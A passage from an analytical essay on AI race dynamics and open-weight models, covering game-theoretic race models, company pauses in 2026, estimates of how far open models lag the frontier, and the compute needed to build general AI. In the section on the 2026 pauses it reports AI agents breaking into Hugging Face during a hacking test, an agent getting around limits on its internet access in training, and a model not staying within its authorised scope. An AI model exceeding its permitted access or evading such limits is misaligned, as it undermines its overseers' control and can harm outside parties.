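The same arithmetic applies to Bostrom's point that a developer in a close race cannot choose a safe AI that performs worse than an unsafe one without falling behind. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so at full enmity and with public information, a leader can be completely safe and still win only if it is at least one unit ahead. With μ = 4, the chance of such a lead is 56 per cent for two teams and 24 per cent for five. If μ falls to 2, the chance for five teams is 3 per cent. The model treats the lower score as a one-time loss. A delay for testing is like that, but an AI slowed by its safeguards is at a disadvantage for as long as it runs, so its developer needs a lead that lasts.

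Racing can also make safety harder to achieve at any given level of capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety research before a more dangerous one arrives. Bostrom thought openness might make this worse by speeding up other AI research more than safety research, since safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway.

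### When luck decides the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a version with two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)).

The paper calls *m* the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, each state is equally likely to win, and when it is very large, the result is the same as in the 2013 model. At *m* = 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

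Races were generally more dangerous when they were more decisive, because giving up safety for a small advantage makes little sense if that advantage hardly changes the odds. Luck also changed the finding about information. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are close and cut corners, or that they are far apart and compete less hard. In the main illustration, the first effect outweighed the second only when *m* was above about 6. Below that, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge.

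The case against release holds both that luck will decide who finishes first and that a close race will make everyone reckless. These claims are in tension, because the more luck decides, the less a group gains by being reckless. Both could still be true if the finish might come at any moment, since skipping six months of tests would then save enough time to matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect luck to matter most when researchers are searching a wide range of ideas for one that works, and least when the new technology is a version of an existing one. The pressure to skip precautions would therefore be strongest if the final step to general AI were routine engineering on top of a published model.

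Their historical cases fit this but do not test the model, because they chose the cases to illustrate it. American physicists openly published important results on nuclear fission while a bomb seemed a distant prospect, and began to conceal them around 1940, when success looked more likely. Secrecy made the missile race of the 1950s worse. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, believing it was far behind, hurried to build its own. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

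Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's system, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because it bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. If the states know nothing about their capabilities, have full enmity and contribute equally to the risk, this can halve the safety they choose. Open release makes it more likely that a loser's system could cause a disaster, since groups that lose the race may go on to run their own systems.

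### Who catches up with whom

A closer race can raise or lower the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. They found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, that state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly close, it will deploy the technology before it is safe to get ahead, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A release could therefore increase the risk by bringing a distant rival closer, or reduce it by letting a very hostile and capable one catch up. Since anyone can download a published model, the developer cannot choose which rivals it helps.

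A private exchange can be more selective than an open release. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a different, dangerous technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose something by breaking it. A developer that has already published all its discoveries has none left to trade in this way.

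Other recent work supports the 2013 finding that more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are divided among more firms, the firms spend more of them on speed and less on safety. They also find that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms are more likely to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike, as they would be if many firms built on one open model. But they also point out that a firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments.

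### Rivals who can see and respond

In the 2013 model, teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react to one another. Real companies can slow down, see whether a rival does the same, and speed up again if it doesn't. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and once the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

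If the risk of disaster from racing is low, the firms will end up racing. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can keep to the pace of safety research without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 30 per cent a year if they raced and by 10 per cent if they paced themselves. They would be better off pacing together only if racing carried a disaster risk equivalent to at least about 20 per cent a year. Most people outside the firms would think that risk far too high, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about other people would slow down at a lower level of risk.

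A tie is less dangerous here than in the 2013 model, where it leads to the most reckless choices. When the two firms are tied and not too far ahead of safety research, they can both pause, because neither has to let the other catch up. Information also has the opposite effect from the 2013 model. If firms can hide their progress until they deploy a system, each is more tempted to build a secret lead, and restraint becomes harder to sustain. Publication might therefore help firms pace themselves, provided they publish their latest work. A company that releases last year's model but keeps its newest one private is still hiding its current progress.

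Restraint also requires trust. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh present an earlier model in which stopping is permanent and each firm may suspect that the other will never stop. If the suspicion is strong enough, both firms race until a disaster occurs. A firm might come to trust one rival that it has watched for years, but it has much less reason to trust several hundred strangers who have downloaded the same AI model, at least one of whom will probably never stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, only the leader creates danger, so a reckless group adds none until it takes the lead.

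There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 participants to race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

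The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In exploratory analyses, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and less likely when they were ahead. The effect of the opponent's choice was consistent, but the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangers that everyone shares.

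### The pauses of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men to illustrate a case where each company would prefer to slow down if the others did.

A month later, Anthropic rewrote its policy on catastrophic risks. The old policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the 2013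 result for public information, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. An Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the policy had always allowed for revising key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The version that took effect in July 2026 still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

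Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks and, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026), held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported a broader pause at OpenAI after an agent got around limits on its internet access during training. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

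In these accounts, the companies stopped because of what their own systems had done, and rivals, whether open-weight or closed, are not among the reasons given. The pauses are evidence against the simplest reading of the 2013 model, since two close competitors gave up time for safety. They fit the later model better, because the incidents gave both companies reason to think the risk was higher than they had assumed. But most of the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, and the two companies' summer pauses came close together, so neither lost much time relative to the other. Shelving a release also restrains a company less than stopping development, since the company can keep using and improving a model that its rivals cannot see.

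In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the United States government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. These executives run companies that keep their strongest models closed, and they know who their main competitors are. An open-weight model would affect their willingness to pause only if it, or something others could quickly build from it, came close enough to threaten their lead. An agreement among the leading companies would then not be enough, because it would not bind people who had already downloaded the model.

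## How close to the frontier are openly released models?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed models that outsiders could test. This open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. The estimates differ a good deal, sometimes for the same model, because they are based on different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

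### Matching dates

The simplest way to measure the lag is to take an open model's score and find when a closed model first matched it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), does this with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several hard tests into one number. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. But by June the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60, so a lag of 3.4 months can go with a large difference in ability.

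The lag also grows until a better open model appears and then drops, so a figure from the day of such a release understates the usual lag. An average over several months is fairer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated one for 1 January to 28 May 2026 using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 as open weights on 20 April. It has an ECI score of 151.6, while Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind when it was released. If no better open model had followed, the lag would have passed six months by 28 May.

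These scores are uncertain, and Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag was four months by this rule, and six months if the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. The 5 per cent rule can count an open model as caught up when it is probably still behind, so six months is closer to what most people mean by catching up.

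The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, between January 2023 and October 2025. The lag varied widely over that period. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open model trained to reason at length before answering, came only four months after the first closed one, OpenAI's o1-preview, but did not fully match it.

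### Tests that developers can prepare for

Developers know which public benchmarks they will be judged by and can train their models to do well on them. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its estimate of the gap may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek V4 Pro as open weights in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with closed models that were two months old. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on benchmarks that CAISI had fixed in advance, some of them private, and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

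CAISI borrowed its method from the marking of exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. On its ability scale, every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were therefore about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

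Some of CAISI's results show how much the choice of test matters:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Software engineering, public (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering, private (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning, semi-private (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
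| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The mathematics test is too easy to separate the models. In software engineering, DeepSeek V4 scored 5 points below Claude Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 points below it on the private one. The larger gap on the private test would be expected if DeepSeek V4's developer had trained it towards the public test, but it could also partly reflect a real weakness at longer work. Models have to rewrite a whole tool in another programming language on the private test, but only fix reported faults in existing programs on the public one.

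Outside evaluators can also underestimate an open model by running it badly. CAISI checked for this by reproducing one of DeepSeek's self-reported scores. CAISI compared the best American models with the best Chinese ones, so the eight-month gap it found is strictly a lag between countries. The gap also serves as an estimate of the open-model lag because DeepSeek V4 was both open and the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

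In July, CAISI repeated the exercise in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and roughly level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's private software test it scored 42 per cent, well below even the older Opus 4.6. The change in the gap from eight months to six is weak evidence that open models were catching up, because the July assessment did not test abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had been well behind.

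### Hacking

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

The range comes from two kinds of test. AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks, at every level of difficulty, as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. The main network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months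 older. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it had lost track of a long plan.

AISI warned that these results don't show how far open models lag behind closed ones in other capabilities. It also declined to predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

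Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3, on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on the 32-step network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code of its choosing on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

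The assessment was preliminary and used few benchmarks, but the differences were large. A single model was ahead of the leading closed models at one kind of programming and far behind them at another. The Decoder, a news site, suggested that this might be due to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation may pass on common skills better than rare ones.

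By October the best open model at hacking was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts it six to seven months behind the frontier on an index of hacking tests. The same list reports a lag of about seven months on working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture. Few people would train a model specifically for that task, and the lag is close to the other estimates from less familiar tests.

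### Biology

A comparison OpenAI made in August 2025 showed almost no gap between open and closed models. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the company tested it for knowledge that might help someone make a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes one test that covered tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

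The result cannot be converted into a lag in months, because the best models, open and closed, all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. A test on which every leading model does about equally well is little help in judging which is more capable. But the result shows that a general lag of several months does not guarantee a lag in a particular dangerous subject. A model that is well behind at long programming tasks may already know nearly as much biology as the leader.

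### Why the estimates run from three months to twelve

The highest estimates of the lag are mostly old. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 to 12 months, but takes that figure from work published in 2024 and 2025. Zhang also gives six months to a year and credits Epoch AI's Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson. The source seems to be their August 2025 article, which measured how soon a model small enough for a consumer's graphics card matches the frontier. Models that small take longer to catch up than the largest open models do.

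Some of the lowest figures come from organisations with an interest in open models. AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *Open source* reported around the start of December that Hugging Face, which hosts most of these models, put the lag at two to five months. *The state of open source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open AI, gives 4.4 months. These figures may still be right, and Mozilla's is close to Epoch AI's.

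Mozilla used data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Mozilla found that this length was doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means the leading closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the leading open model can.

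| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Combined index, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subject areas | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 |
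| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, while Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag rose slightly. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But open models improve partly by copying closed ones, so their progress may slow as they have less left to copy.

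### The leading open models in late 2026

According to Mozilla, the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. Chinese companies had made most of the strongest open models until then, but two large American companies released their own in the autumn.

In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. nextbigwhat's *Muse Spark Open* (2026) repeats the claim that the model is the most capable American open-weight model so far, and says it can run on a high-end Apple desktop. Amazon followed on 2 December with Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion for each piece of text it processes. According to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026), Amazon built the infrastructure behind Ergo from scratch in 11 months.

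| Open model | Developer | Date in 2026 | Results beside closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | Amazon | December | Beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Amazon's own internal tasks |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | October | No independent comparison found |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | By August | Six to seven months behind at hacking |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 32% on the Chrome test; leading US models averaged 76% |
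| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April | 800 on CAISI's ability scale; GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 |

Amazon's claim for Ergo implies a lag of at most about seven months on those tasks, because GPT-5.5 came out in late April. Amazon says it did not train Ergo on the tasks, but it chose them, and its claim needs outside confirmation for the same reason DeepSeek's did. Mediasat describes GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as the previous generation of closed models. Google had released a newer closed model, Gemini 4 Neon, two weeks before Ergo.

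Commercial use is some evidence that the scores reflect real ability. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, despite the attention it received. But they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that produced most of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

### From a lag to a lead

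The lag measures how soon anyone can download a capability that people could previously only rent from its developer. In the earlier model, careful groups finish the last step at a rate of 0.95 a month and then need six months for safety work, while careless groups finish it at a rate of 0.05 a month. Suppose that nobody else can begin the last step until an open model reaches the point where the careful groups started. The careful groups' lead then equals the lag. With a four-month lag, the careless groups have about three months to overtake, because the careful groups take about a month to finish the last step and their lead covers only four of the six months of safety work. A careless group then finishes first about 14 per cent of the time. With an eight-month lag, the careful groups have usually finished everything before anyone else can start, and a careless group finishes first less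 than 1 per cent of the time. The choice between Epoch AI's figure and CAISI's therefore matters a great deal if safety work takes about half a year, and much less if it takes a few weeks or several years.

The real lead may be longer than any of these figures, because they are based only on models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI points out that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. When a company does release a model, its staff have usually had it for some time.

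Matching a level that another developer has reached is also easier than going beyond it. A follower knows that the goal is possible and can often train on the leading model's outputs. A developer that releases an open model four months after a comparable closed one has shown that it could catch up in that time, but the people who download the model may still be unable to build the next frontier model in another four months, or at all.

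## Could anyone who holds a near-frontier model finish the job?

In August 2026, Scott Alexander withdrew part of his 2015 case against openness. In a note at the end of *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he explained that he and OpenAI's other early critics had not yet known how much AI would depend on computing power and large-scale training. They had expected AI to consist of algorithms that could simply leak, letting anyone with a copy become a frontier laboratory. He wrote that people who download an open-weight model today "can use it but not improve upon it".

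Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since Alexander says in the same post that anyone can retrain an open model to hack. He seems to mean that most people who hold an open model cannot use it to build something better than the best closed models. If so, some groups with a released model are much closer to finishing general AI than others, and the premise that anyone can take the final step is false for most of them. Alexander now calls himself neutral on open weights, partly because he expects closed developers to keep a lead of about six months, which would give people time to prepare.

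### What the weights leave out

Building a more capable model takes most of what went into the last one, and the weights contain little of that. Hardware is the most obvious gap. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours to train its Grok 4 model, enough to keep 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, busy for more than three months.

A developer can also publish a model's weights but keep its training data private. Besides text and code, that data now includes training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model attempts many times while software scores the results. People who download the model can observe what it learned, but they cannot recover the tasks used to train it.

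Hardware and data are of little use without people who can run a large training job. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this as a sophisticated engineering challenge, partly because keeping a very large number of connected chips fully occupied is hard. Bostrom noted in 2017 that companies do original research partly to build the skill they need to keep up with the field. A group that has only downloaded finished models will have less of that skill.

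The group also has to find out what to train. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The size of the final run therefore understates the computing power needed to develop a better model. Publishing the full recipe would spare other groups many of those experiments, far more than publishing the weights alone.

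Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. Muse Spark Open, for example, reportedly fits on a high-end desktop computer. But a group that wants thousands of copies to work on AI research at once needs a data centre, even if the model is free.

Anyone who holds the weights has the result of all the model's training so far. That helps a lot if general AI needs only some extra training on top of an existing model, and much less if it needs a new model trained from scratch.

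### A very large training run on a thousand chips

Nobody knows how much computing the final step would take, but the largest known training run can serve as a proxy. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest. Its training took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations and cost an estimated $490 million. Both figures depend on vague public statements by xAI, so they could be quite inaccurate.

Suppose a group has 1,000 H100s and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each. The run would take

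5 × 10²⁶ / (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁹ seconds,

or about 40 years. Epoch AI's estimate of chip-hours implies that xAI got more out of each chip, which would bring the time down to 28 years. This is not a poor group, either. At the rental price Epoch AI uses, about $2 an hour for each chip, 1,000 chips cost around $18 million a year.

The time falls as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computation. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, four years of progress would cut the computation needed by a factor of 81 (3⁴). The same 1,000 chips could then finish in about six months, for about $9 million in rent.

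A threefold gain is within the range of past estimates, but the range is wide. Pilz and colleagues collected several, which imply these yearly rates:

| Evidence | Gain per year | Time for the run after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to match AlexNet, an early image classifier, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 4.6 years |
| Computing needed for 93% accuracy on the ImageNet image test, 2012–2022 | 2.5 times | 1 year |
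| Cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2 times | 5 months |
| Cost of 93% accuracy on ImageNet, 2017–2021 | 3.8 times | 2 months |

The last two rows measure cost, so they include the falling price of chips. They apply to a group that keeps spending the same amount and rents more chips as prices fall. The GPT-3 figure is a company's claim about its own work. The other three come from image recognition, and the final step to general AI might get cheaper at a very different rate.

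A group with few chips finishes sooner if it waits for these gains than if it starts at once. If it waits *t* years and then trains with the best methods available, it finishes after *t* + 40/3ᵗ years. The fastest option is to wait about 3.4 years and then train for 11 months, a little over four years in total. A group with 10,000 chips could finish in about two years and three months. One with 100,000 chips would finish soonest by starting immediately, and would need about five months. At this rate of progress, a group with a tenth of the hardware finishes roughly two years later.

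With a delay of that length, careful groups in the earlier model of the race would almost never lose, because they need six months for safety work and would have two years before anyone careless could begin. This assumes that the careful groups are the ones with the hardware, but a company can own a large data centre without being careful.

The example also treats the final step as a complete training run. If the step took a hundredth as much computing, because the public weights already contained the rest, 1,000 chips could do it in about five months with today's methods. If it took a ten-thousandth, they could do it in a day and a half. Whether anyone could finish therefore depends on the size of the final step, which nobody has measured.

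### Who has the chips

At the end of 2025, at least five developers had enough hardware to repeat Grok 4's training within a month. Epoch AI measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak speed as a developer's chips. The times below use the same speed per chip as the worked example.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | Time for a run of Grok 4's size |
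|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 8 days |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 9 days |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 12 days |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 15 days |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 24 days |

No company would devote all its chips to one run. In 2025, for example, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and serving customers. The capacity estimates are also uncertain, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

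Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* finds that Google alone owns about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these companies and a few others, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains.

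The record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count. In December 2025, Lee calculated that the largest site of the time could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 more than 20 times a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month*, 2025). Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic first in November 2026. Its chips and other computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the average of about 800 that the city of San Diego uses.

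These figures make access look more restricted than it is, because people can rent chips. Epoch AI finds that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top laboratories, though it expects the laboratories' share to grow. Chips also reach buyers whom governments want to exclude. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. A developer that had all of them in one place could repeat Grok 4's training in about three weeks.

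Training on this scale is also becoming more common. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model in Epoch AI's records to pass 10²⁶ operations, which is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. If current trends continue, Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The number of developers will be smaller, because one developer can train several of these models.

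If the final step needs hardware like this, perhaps ten or twenty groups could take it today. In the earlier example with a six-month pause, reducing the field from 500 groups to 10 lowered the chance of a careless winner from 26 to 1.5 per cent. Alexander's revision is therefore reassuring about amateurs and most terrorists, but much less so about Dr. Amoral, the careless builder in his original essay, who already had a supercomputer.

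### Cheaper training and the order of arrival

Since training gets cheaper every year, it might seem that small groups must eventually draw level. Pilz and colleagues explain why they may not. In their account, hardware turns a sum of money *i* into an amount of computing, and algorithms turn that computing into a model's performance *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Here *f*ₕ depends on the price of chips and *f*ₐ on the efficiency of the algorithms. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less, so more groups can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But a given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect, so the groups with the biggest budgets benefit too.

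A hypothetical "Capability X" appears once performance passes some threshold. At first, nobody can afford it. After one round of improvements, a large investor reaches it. After a second, a company with a moderate budget does, and after a third, an individual does. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond it. If Capability X is general AI, large investors reach it first, though individuals eventually reach it too.

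In the worked example, four years of efficiency gains cut a small group's training time from 40 years to six months. The same gains make the largest developers 81 times as efficient, and those developers are also buying more hardware. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another four years at that rate would bring a 625-fold increase, although such growth may not last. Epoch AI notes that once the top laboratories use most of the world's AI chips, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make more.

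Pilz and colleagues first assumed that everyone's budget stays constant and that everyone gets the same improvements. They think large investors have a greater advantage than these assumptions suggest, because these companies hire many of the best researchers, often find new methods first and increasingly keep them private. Some also design their own chips.

Small groups can catch up where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that the leaders had almost nothing to gain from a larger budget. General AI may have no such ceiling, since the fear of superintelligence is that systems will keep improving. But a group could cause a disaster without matching the leader, if it reaches the level at which a badly built system becomes dangerous. If the first general AI cannot prevent or contain later ones,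 its head start gives people time to prepare, but they will still face the danger Bergal described, that very many people will be able to build unsafe systems.

When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone gets its capabilities that day without paying to train it. Training a more capable successor still costs about as much as before, unless the released model helps people build it.

### Hardware or ideas

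This reasoning assumes that most groups mainly lack hardware. If they lack only a final idea, openness helps small groups much more, as Bostrom argued. In 2017, he thought it was unclear whether a shortage of hardware or of ideas would hold AI back.

He also thought that if hardware is scarce and the algorithms are public, influence over advanced AI might spread more widely than under secrecy. People can buy computing power, governments can partly control it, and one company could more easily make a critical discovery alone than acquire most of the world's computers.

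Spending patterns suggest that hardware is a constraint now. According to Epoch AI, companies are approaching $1 trillion a year in capital spending on AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the hardware serves customers rather than research. Companies may also be using so much computing power because nobody has found a better method. If someone does find one, the chips to run it will already exist. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If a crucial idea takes longer to find, more groups will be able to use it immediately.

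### If one gaming computer is enough

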